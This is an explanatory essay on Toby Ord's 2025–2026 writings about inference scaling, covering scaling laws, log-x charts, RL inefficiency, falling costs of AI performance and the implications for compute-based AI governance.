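# Toby Ord on inference scaling: diminishing returns, agent reliability and the consequences for AI governance

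## Where AI developers spend computing power, and what Ord wrote about it

Inference scaling means getting better answers from an AI model by running more computation each time someone uses it. It became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Until then, the leading companies had improved their models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text, and many proposals for governing AI were based on the assumption that this would continue. During 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote a series of essays arguing that the newer methods require steeply increasing amounts of computation for further progress, and that much of AI governance would therefore need rethinking.

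Ord is a senior researcher at the University of Oxford who has also advised Google DeepMind and the United Nations, according to *Toby Ord*, his profile page at Forethought, a research organisation that published several of the essays. Most readers know him for *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The book gave a chance of around one in ten that AI would destroy most of humanity's potential this century, as the host recalled when Ord appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Although Ord has doubts about scaling, he does not expect AI progress to stall. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that was doubling the pace of science and technology, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

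### Training once, running many times

In AI, "compute" means the amount of processing a job takes. Developers use it at three main stages, two of them before a model is released to the public.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The training software gives the model the opening of a passage, the model predicts the next token (a chunk of text about as long as a short word), and the software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the network) to make the correct token slightly more likely. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. After trillions of these predictions, the developer has a base model, which contains some information about nearly every subject people have written on and answers questions without first reasoning through them.

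Post-training then makes the base model usable, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. The part that matters for Ord's argument is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. RL works well for mathematics and programming because a machine can check the results. Developers use it to make reasoning models such as o1. Ord explains in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reposted, that feedback comes far less often in RL than in pretraining. The model learns from every token in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether its answer is right. The reasoning chains of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, ran to as many as 32,000 tokens.

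The third place is inference, which means running the finished model. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared a model to an employee. Pretraining is like the employee's education, through school, university and perhaps graduate school, and inference is like time spent on the job. An employer who wants a better report for a client can hire someone with more education, or give a current employee 100 minutes to write it instead of 10. A model given more time can draft, criticise and rearrange its work, then show only the result.

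An employer pays for the extra 90 minutes on every report. Longer reasoning during inference likewise adds to the cost of every task, so the total rises as more customers use the model. A developer trains a given model only once, so the training cost per task falls with heavier use.

Researchers measure the computing power used in a training run by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Ord puts GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore each took roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before, a little under two orders of magnitude.

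In an appendix to his February 2025 essay on governance, Ord writes the lifetime compute of a model as approximately

$$C \approx ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + dNI$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *d* the number of questions users ask and *I* the number of tokens the model writes per answer. The formula leaves out constant multipliers, so it is useful mainly for comparing sizes. For a GPT-4-class model, Ord takes *N* as 10¹², *D* as 10¹³ and *I* as 1,000. Pretraining then comes to about 10²⁵ and one answer to 10¹⁵, so ten billion answers use as much compute as pretraining. A company with a billion users would reach that total after ten questions per user. If the model reasons for 100 times as long, 100 million answers are enough to match pretraining. A developer who wanted only one answer could let the model write trillions of tokens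 before total compute changed much.

The formula also shows that "one-off" is a slight simplification, because *N* appears in the inference term as well as the pretraining term, so a bigger model takes more compute to run. Under the usual recipe, developers use a tenfold increase in training compute to roughly triple both the parameters and the data. Every later answer then takes about three times as much compute, compared with ten times as much for a tenfold increase in reasoning length.

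Companies publish little about how they divide their spending, and the best outside figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for inference, with research taking the larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. It derives the inference figure from a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, assuming that the remaining 60% was the cost of serving customers. Spending has grown quickly since, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

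These splits look more even than Ord's remark that commercial frontier models usually consume more compute in deployment than in training would suggest. However, Ord compares a model's use with its training, whereas a company's research budget also covers other work. Denain and Wu (2026) list this work in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*: experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before the developer commits to a final run, models that are never released, and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for other models to learn from.

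Synthetic data blurs the division between the three places where compute is spent, because producing it is itself inference. A lab can let a model reason at length on hard problems, keep the best results and train the next model on them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, mentions reports that OpenAI made o3, the successor to o1, partly by running o1 many times in this way. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, therefore treats the distinction between inference-at-deployment and inference-during-training as crucial. Inference-at-deployment is compute that a company spends on serving users, and its cost recurs with each task. Inference-during-training is compute used inside the lab to make a better model, so its cost is again one-off.

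Researchers often call inference compute "test-time compute", and the terminology is still changing. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of methods. Some improve results with extra compute only up to the largest amount the model used per task in training, while others keep improving results past that point. According to Tillman, the second kind is more recent, and labs are still learning to get the most out of it.

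### The o1 chart

Several of Ord's arguments start from a chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1 on 12 September. Its two panels plot the model's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy is measured as "pass@1", the share of problems that the model gets right with a single attempt at each. It rises with the compute used for RL training in the left panel, and with the compute the model uses to think at test time in the right panel. The dots in both panels rise in nearly a straight line, and OpenAI writes in the caption that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute.

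However, the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiplications rather than equal amounts, and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. An imaginary model might answer 20% of exam questions correctly when it spends $1 on each, 40% at $10, 60% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. Those four points form a straight line when cost is on a logarithmic axis, even though the first extra 20 percentage points cost $9 a question and the last 20 cost $900. On an ordinary axis 20 centimetres long, the first three points would fall within the leftmost two centimetres and the fourth would be at the far right.

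The logarithmic charts people usually see have the logarithm on the vertical axis. In the standard plot of Moore's law, for example, a straight line shows exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. When the logarithm is on the horizontal axis, a straight line shows diminishing returns. The technical names for the two kinds of chart, "log-linear" and "linear-log", are easy to confuse, so in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), on Forethought's site, Ord proposed calling the kind with a logarithmic horizontal axis a log-x chart. He added that the line cannot stay straight forever, because no model can score above 100%. Over a wide enough range of compute, it bends into an S.

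OpenAI also left the numbers off both horizontal axes. The chart shows that accuracy rose with each multiplication of compute, but not how much compute was used, so readers can't tell whether an answer at the right-hand edge cost a few cents or hundreds of dollars. The slopes in the two panels are still visible, and Ord later used them to compare RL training with inference.

According to the same post, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts per problem, and to 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. Repeated attempts are a second way to use inference compute, alongside longer reasoning, and going from one attempt to 1,000 added 19 percentage points.

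### The essays in order

Ord published eight essays on scaling in 2025 and a technical report that reworked one of them, then two follow-ups early in 2026.

- *The Scaling Paradox*, 13 January 2025. AI has improved impressively from year to year and poorly per unit of compute; Ord sets out how both can be true.
- *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart*, 21 January. The essay on Forethought's site is a guide to reading the new charts, with a warning that they made the results of o1 and o3 look better than they were.
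- *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, 12 February. Ord works through what changes for regulators, companies and security if compute moves from pretraining to inference.
- *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, 7 May. A constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (as measured in human working time) could explain why AI agents, models that carry out multi-step jobs on their own, do worse on longer ones.
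- *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, 19 September, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reposted in October. Per hour of training, RL offers a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information to learn from as pretraining does.
- *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, 3 October. Ord divides the improvement in one reasoning model between better training and longer thinking, and credits most of it to longer thinking.
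- *How Well Does RL Scale?*, 20 October. His answer is that it scales worse than either pretraining or inference.
- *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, October. This is the technical report, a revision of the February essay for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy.
- *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, 22 December. Agents can manage longer and longer tasks, and Ord asks whether the price of an hour's worth of their work is going up too.
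- *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, 4 February 2026. New analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate he had proposed in May.
- *Broad Timelines*, 19 March 2026. Since experts disagree so widely about when AI will transform the world, people should plan for a wide range of dates.

Ord's eight essays from 2025 are also collected on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as *The Scaling Series*. Only one had appeared there before 2 February 2026, when Tremlett and Ord (2026) posted *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* to invite readers to respond.

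Ord softened his governance argument between February and October 2025. In February he wrote that a rapid shift to inference-at-deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds, meaning legal rules that apply only above a set number of training FLOP. By October he wrote that the shift would "potentially undermine" such rules. He also raised the imagined ceiling on pretraining from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5. In the first version, he had argued that stolen model weights (the parameters themselves) would lose value if running the model became expensive. He later added an exception for a thief who needs only a few answers, about a biological weapon for example, and can afford to spend heavily on each.

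## Ord's case that each gain takes far more compute than the last

For years AI companies improved their models by enlarging the pretraining runs. Then unnamed employees of the leading labs reported that going well beyond the size of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, and Ord concluded that this kind of scaling had stalled. The companies turned to reinforcement learning, which at first raised scores with very little extra compute, but by his estimate it scales too poorly to drive much more progress. The remaining option is to scale inference, which requires the extra compute again for every answer. Ord also thinks that longer reasoning gives a model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent. In October 2025 he wrote that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

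Ord's argument depends on the claim that equal gains take ever larger multiples of compute in pretraining, RL and inference. He first made the case in *The Scaling Paradox*, using the same research that had persuaded the industry to scale up.

### What it costs to halve the loss

Researchers judge pretraining by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in the text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average over many tokens. A model that guessed blindly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. At a loss of 6, a model typically gives the right token a chance of about 1 in 400, and at a loss of 3 about 1 in 20.

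Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss fell as they used larger models, more data and more compute. They found that it followed power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the network's design, such as its width and depth, made little difference within a wide range. For compute, the relationship is

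$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

where *L* is the loss and *C* the compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2²⁰, or about a million. Ord reads the same figure off the original chart, where the loss drops from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ on the horizontal scale.

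The chart looks more encouraging because its line falls steadily from one corner to the other. Both axes are logarithmic, but the vertical axis covers about half an order of magnitude and the horizontal axis covers many. The plotting software stretched the vertical axis to fill the same space. Any falling power law would look much the same when drawn this way. If both axes had the same scale, the line would be nearly flat.

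To make the exponent easier to grasp, Ord defines accuracy, *a*, as the reciprocal of the loss, so that halving the loss means doubling accuracy. The law then becomes

$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

where *k* is a constant. He works out similar laws for the other two inputs, with the data needed growing as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. These powers are the rounded reciprocals of the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues estimated, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Halving the loss would take roughly 1,500 times the data or 9,000 times the parameters, so long as a shortage of the other did not get in the way. Compute has the highest power of the three because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a developer who increases both pays for the product.

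Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but that exponent is seldom above 3. With an exponent of 3, doubling accuracy would take eight times the compute. Ord's exponents are much higher, so doubling accuracy would take far more.

### Better algorithms and the constant *k*

Models have improved because of better algorithms as well as more hardware. Ord's essay uses Epoch AI's estimates that, at the time, training compute was growing fourfold a year and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Multiplied together, these give about twelvefold growth a year in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for how well developers use it.

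According to Ord, the algorithmic part of this growth lowers *k* but not the exponent of 20. After a year of research, reaching any given level of accuracy takes a third of the compute it did before, but doubling accuracy from the developer's current level still takes a million times as much compute. He compares this to repeatedly reducing the constant factor in an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially, which computer scientists would not call great progress.

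The mathematics is right, but the comparison makes the improvement sound smaller than it is. A constant that falls to a third of its value every year is falling exponentially. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows a millionfold in about five and a half years, and algorithmic improvement alone would achieve that in less than thirteen. How long this can last is uncertain. In the log-x essay on Forethought's site, Ord guessed that more than three orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement remained, though not an unlimited number. At a factor of three a year, three orders of magnitude would last a little over six years. His argument therefore gives good reason to think that progress depends on a continuing supply of discoveries and money, but it doesn't show when either will run out.

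The exponent can also vary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Ord also thinks the slope could change. People learn to think without reading the entire internet, which he takes as proof that better-scaling ways of learning exist. If someone found one, they could immediately run it on the enormous data centres already built for current methods.

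### The comparison with brute force

Most users see a model's scores on exams and other benchmarks rather than its loss, and the returns to compute are worse for those scores. They form a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, which means that the compute required grows exponentially with the score. Such growth is typical of brute force, in which a program tries one possibility after another. Each extra digit on a combination lock, for instance, multiplies the number of combinations by ten.

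OpenAI's chart for o1 has this straight line, but that alone doesn't prove that o1 works by brute force, because some refined methods also need exponentially more compute. Ord therefore looked for a case in which researchers had deliberately used brute force, and found one in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had language models attempt each problem many times, sometimes thousands, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They call the share of problems solved this way "coverage". The attempts are independent, so a model learns nothing from its earlier failures.

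One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to repair real faults in open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a Chinese programming model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%, so a weaker model beat it just by making more attempts. Across the benchmarks, coverage often rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts, much as o1's accuracy rose with thinking time.

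It helps to ask why repetition should give a straight line at all. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose every problem in SWE-bench Lite had the same *p* of 15.9%. Ten attempts would then solve 82% of them, and 250 would solve practically all. Coverage after 250 attempts was only 56%, so the problems must differ enormously in difficulty. The model solves some nearly every time and others once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, and each tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve another group of harder problems. The slope of a log-x line therefore depends on the mix of problems in a benchmark as well as the method used to solve them. A better method would be tested on the same mix, so its line can be just as straight.

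This supports Ord's cautious conclusion that the chart didn't show how far o1 had improved on brute force. He guessed that it had improved, since otherwise OpenAI would hardly have needed so long to develop it. OpenAI's AIME scores allow a rough check. By Ord's reading of the chart, 100 times as much thinking raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. Making 1,000 attempts per problem instead of one raised o1's score by 19 points, or only about 6 per tenfold increase. The comparison is unfair to repetition, which started near the top of the exam's scale, where any curve flattens, and relied on an imperfect scoring function to pick the right answer. Even so, the gap suggests that o1's long reasoning did something that repeated guessing could not.

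Repetition also requires an easy way to recognise a correct answer. Brown and colleagues point out that higher coverage directly improves performance in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can test every attempt. Someone who asks for legal advice 250 times may well get one excellent answer but have no way to tell which it is.

### What good progress would look like

A high score is weak evidence of a better model if the developer spent much more to get it. Ord made this complaint about o3's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles because OpenAI had not tested its models at the same cost. He asks developers to plot performance over a range of inference budgets, with overlapping ranges for old and new models, and to include brute force and human performance on the same chart.

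He would then look for a change in the shape of the curve. One possibility is a higher plateau, as when earlier systems level off at 40% on a benchmark however much compute they use and a new one reaches 80%. Another is a steeper slope, which Ord illustrates with game-playing programs. A program using the standard "minimax" method examines every move, every reply and every reply to that, so the number of positions grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. With 30 moves available at each turn, looking six moves ahead means examining about 730 million positions. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case this halves the exponent, leaving about 27,000 positions to examine. The number still grows exponentially, but the program can now look twice as far ahead with the same compute.

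Ord found an example of a steeper slope in a chart from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The chart plots performance on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed, for several language models and for human experts. The human curve is steeper than the models' curves because people kept making good use of extra hours after the models' progress had slowed.

Ord is less impressed when a curve only shifts to the left, because the new model then reaches the same scores for a constant fraction of the old cost. Users might value that more than he does. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 30 points, a model that costs a third as much to run scores about 14 points higher for the same money. That is a large difference on most exams, although a steeper slope would be worth more as budgets grow.

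### How much depends on the choice of measure

The 20th power in Ord's formula is partly a result of how he defines accuracy. He could instead have used the typical probability that a model gives to the right token. As the loss falls from 6 to 3, his accuracy doubles, while that probability rises about twentyfold, from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. A million times the compute is a lot of compute for either gain, but "double the accuracy" has meaning only under Ord's definition and does not mean that the model is right twice as often. The relationship between compute and loss does not depend on that definition, and in it ten times the compute removes about a tenth of the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly concludes from the small exponents that large multiples of compute give only modest reductions in loss.

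A more technical difficulty is that no model can bring the loss down to zero. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable: a stranger's telephone number, or which of two equally good words the writer happened to choose. The same text therefore gives the basic scaling law as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, *A* is a constant and *α* is the exponent. The power law applies to the excess above the floor. Anyone who fits a power law to the whole loss, floor included, gets a smaller exponent, equal at any given point to *α* times the share of the loss that is still removable. If half of the present loss were unremovable, for example, an exponent of 0.05 for the whole would correspond to 0.1 for the excess. Halving the excess would then take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times the compute, instead of a million.

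Because of the floor, the removable part of the loss is easier to reduce than Ord's calculation suggests. But halving the whole loss may be impossible with any amount of compute, which supports his pessimism. The floor also offers another explanation for a pattern in the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of scaling by Hoffmann and colleagues. Ord noticed that the paper's line for loss against compute bends away from a straight power law, and he took this as a sign of even worse scaling. On logarithmic axes, a curve with a floor bends this way even when the loss above the floor follows a perfect power law.

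The biggest gap in the calculation is that it doesn't show how much a lower loss improves ability. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute, like those behind GPT-3 and GPT-4, lowers the loss by only 19%. Yet Ord describes both steps as very perceptible leaps, and writes that GPT-3 showed signs of capturing concepts that GPT-2 could not.

A small fall in loss can go with a large gain in ability. For example, one token in a hundred of a text might be the answer to a sum, with the rest ordinary prose. If a model goes from giving those answers a 1 in 20 chance to near certainty, its average loss falls by 0.03. On a loss of 3, that is an improvement of only 1%, even though the model has learned arithmetic. A scaling law can therefore predict loss accurately without predicting how much more useful the next model will be.

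### Poor returns on compute, fast progress by the year

Ord accepts most of this. He called his essay a paradox because he thinks AI progress is fast when measured against time and poor when measured against resources. Models have improved rapidly from year to year, largely because companies were quadrupling their training compute annually. He counts that growth in compute as a cost, however impressive the logistics. Per dollar or per FLOP, he thinks progress is probably getting worse on most measures. He finds the scaling laws remarkable because they are smooth and have held for so long, which makes them good evidence that the returns to scaling are predictable but poor.

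Ord argues that people such as Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper, found the scaling laws so exciting because they saw how much room there was to spend. A big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the result might be AI that could replace more than half of all human labour. Steeply rising costs matter less to someone who expects to reach something extremely valuable before the money runs out. Inefficient scaling might also get a company to the point where its models can find algorithmic improvements themselves. Ord compares this to reaching the bottom of an escalator and then riding it up some number of floors.

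Ord also considers revenue, which may grow much faster than any technical measure of quality because a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes can be suitable for work that its predecessor could not do at all. If revenue grew faster than compute, each extra dollar of compute would earn more than the last. Ord suggests that this would explain why so few companies compete at the frontier and why each invests as much as it can. For that to happen, a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used 70 times the compute, would have to bring in more than 70 times the revenue. Ord offers no figures for this possibility. Companies could still profit if revenue grew more slowly, as long as each generation of models paid for the next training run, until they ran short of electricity, chips or data.

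### When one expensive answer is enough

The same reasoning about value leads to an objection to Ord's treatment of inference. Spending ten times as much on each question may raise the average score on a benchmark by only a few percentage points and hardly be worth the money. But a single hard problem is either solved or not, and if $100 of reasoning never solves it and $100,000 does, the average is little help in judging whether the larger sum is well spent. Some problems, such as proving a theorem, also need solving only once, so the cost is one-off, like the cost of training.

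In 2026, AI systems solved a long series of open problems in mathematics, and in two cases the amount of compute is public. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations of fluid motion break down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. Agents running an internal model found the proof about 88 hours after launch, having written about 130 billion tokens. Including their work on other famous problems, they wrote about 300 billion. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The internal model's actual running cost is unknown.

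This is close to what the objection describes. It also took little compute compared with training a model. By Ord's formula for lifetime compute, generating 130 billion tokens would add only about 1% to the pretraining compute of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

The run took more than a single query, since OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). There may also have been a route that needed less compute. Willison recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved.

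OpenAI published a much cheaper set of results a month later, on 6 October 2026. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents solutions to hundreds of open problems and reports that each took, on average, compute equal to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed. OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Counting the failed attempts, and assuming each cost as much as a successful one, the price per result rises to about $1,100 to $11,000.

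The Navier–Stokes proof therefore took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as a typical result in the October release. Compute use probably also varied within that release. Its most striking paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. OpenAI did not use the standard procedure to obtain this result, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

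These cases partly support the objection, since a company spent millions of dollars on one problem and got an answer of great scientific interest. But nobody knows whether a smaller budget would have failed, and most of the October results needed no great expense. OpenAI says a "step change" in the internal model's performance encouraged it to try the Millennium problems, so a better model was at least part of the reason for the success. A more direct test would be to give the same model a thousand times the compute on the roughly 3,600 problems it left unsolved in October and see how many it solves.

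Very expensive answers are also easiest to justify in mathematics, because software can check a proof and everyone can use it afterwards. But a company that wants ten thousand contracts reviewed has to pay for ten thousand separate answers, so the price of each matters a great deal.

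## Whether AI that reasons at length stays expensive to use

Ord sees the recurring cost of each answer as a serious drawback of the industry's move to reasoning models. He estimates that RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but that the models used about 30 times as much inference to reach their headline scores.

Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, agrees with much of this. If a model can already solve a task given enough inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, but largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Harder tasks often take more steps anyway. A customer who wants the new ability therefore pays a lot for each use.

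Epoch AI doubts that the bill stays large. It estimates, "very roughly", that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. In its example, the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model might do the job for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. (Epoch AI also thinks Ord's estimate of the returns to RL rests on thin data, which is a separate dispute.)

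The price of a fixed level of ability can fall while the price of the best ability available rises. Suppose the best model costs $10 a task this year and next year's best costs $20, but by then a small new model can match this year's best for $1. A customer who was happy with this year's quality will then pay a tenth as much, while one who always buys the best will pay double. Epoch AI's evidence is mostly about the price of a fixed level of ability, and Ord's is mostly about the price of the best.

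### How the same ability gets cheaper

In Ord's formula for lifetime compute, the compute needed for one answer is proportional to the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens it writes. The cost of the answer also depends on the price of each operation. Developers and chipmakers have been lowering all three.

Better training lets a smaller model match an older, larger one. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer has a frontier model write out good reasoning on many problems and then trains a smaller model to imitate that reasoning. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI credits Anthropic with making Claude much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

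Engineers have also found ways to produce the same tokens with less work. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which is quicker than writing them one at a time. Other methods compress the results a model stores about the text so far. Each new generation of chips also lowers the price of an operation. These savings multiply. If a model has half the parameters, writes half as many tokens and runs on chips that cost 1.4 times less to use, each answer costs about 5.6 times less.

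Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting matched that score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell by only about a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. An index of token prices would have risen over the same period.

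Other researchers found a similar range. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which draws on a large collection of benchmark prices, estimates that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributes the fall to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. The paper also supports Ord, since it concludes that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

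Epoch AI gives reasons why the fall in prices might slow down or be smaller than it looks. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well their developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on the benchmarks researchers use to measure the fall. A customer with unusual work may therefore find that a cheap model matches the old expensive one on benchmarks but does worse on that work.

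### Roodman and Emberson's thirteenfold estimate

In September, Epoch AI published *The plunging price of thought*, the more rigorous study promised in the February newsletter. Roodman (2026), who wrote it with Luke Emberson, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall each year.

To get this figure, the researchers worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different times on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They compared costs across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so the estimate reflects both the length of an answer and the price of its tokens. It improves on an older Epoch AI estimate, which used prices per million tokens and found annual falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold. The February newsletter had already called that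 estimate less than ideal because it left out reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to contamination, where test questions leak into the training data.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the report and illustrates it with GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. An OpenAI model released on 31 January 2025 scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but it was presumably o3-mini, because OpenAI had not released the full o3 by April 2025.

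That is a 725-fold fall, compared with about 45-fold over the same period at the average rate of 13-fold a year. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. They didn't always fall steadily. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the FrontierMath costs in the report changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

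The cost of reaching a given score also falls more slowly over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language-model prices, describes an extreme case in which reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, which it attributes to DeepSeek-R1. Competition can remove a profit margin only once, so part of the early fall is a poor guide to how quickly the underlying cost will keep falling.

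Some accounts of the report, including Roodman and Bye's own, refer to a fall over the past five years, but the benchmark measurements cover only three. The longer series goes back to OpenAI's full release of GPT-3 in November 2021, and the researchers call the evidence for those earlier years coarser. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to AI's market cost and that readers should not treat the numbers as exact.

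Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the summary, raised the separate possibility that investors may be paying for some of the fall in prices by letting AI companies sell at a loss. Prices alone can't rule this out, but Anthropic's reported 40% gross margin in 2025 suggests that at least one leading company charged its customers more than it spent on serving them. A company can do that and still lose money overall because of its spending on research and training.

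### Why average token prices have fallen more slowly

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of the wider market, gives a much smaller figure. It matched more than 21,000 list prices with estimates of the models' ability based on benchmark scores. Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token, which counts a better model at the same price as a price cut, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. That makes a token about 1.7 times cheaper each year, compared with 13 times for the cost of a benchmark score in Roodman's report.

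Zhu's main index averages prices across the models on sale, whereas Roodman tracks the lowest cost of getting a particular result. Zhu's index also uses the price per token, so it misses any saving from shorter answers. Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman and Emberson's data, so Zhu concludes that it cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

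Zhu found that list prices for individual models fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Nearly all the savings came from better models that developers introduced at similar prices, including DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5. A company that kept a product on one model would have saved very little. To get the large savings, a company has to keep switching models and check each time that the new one works for its purposes.

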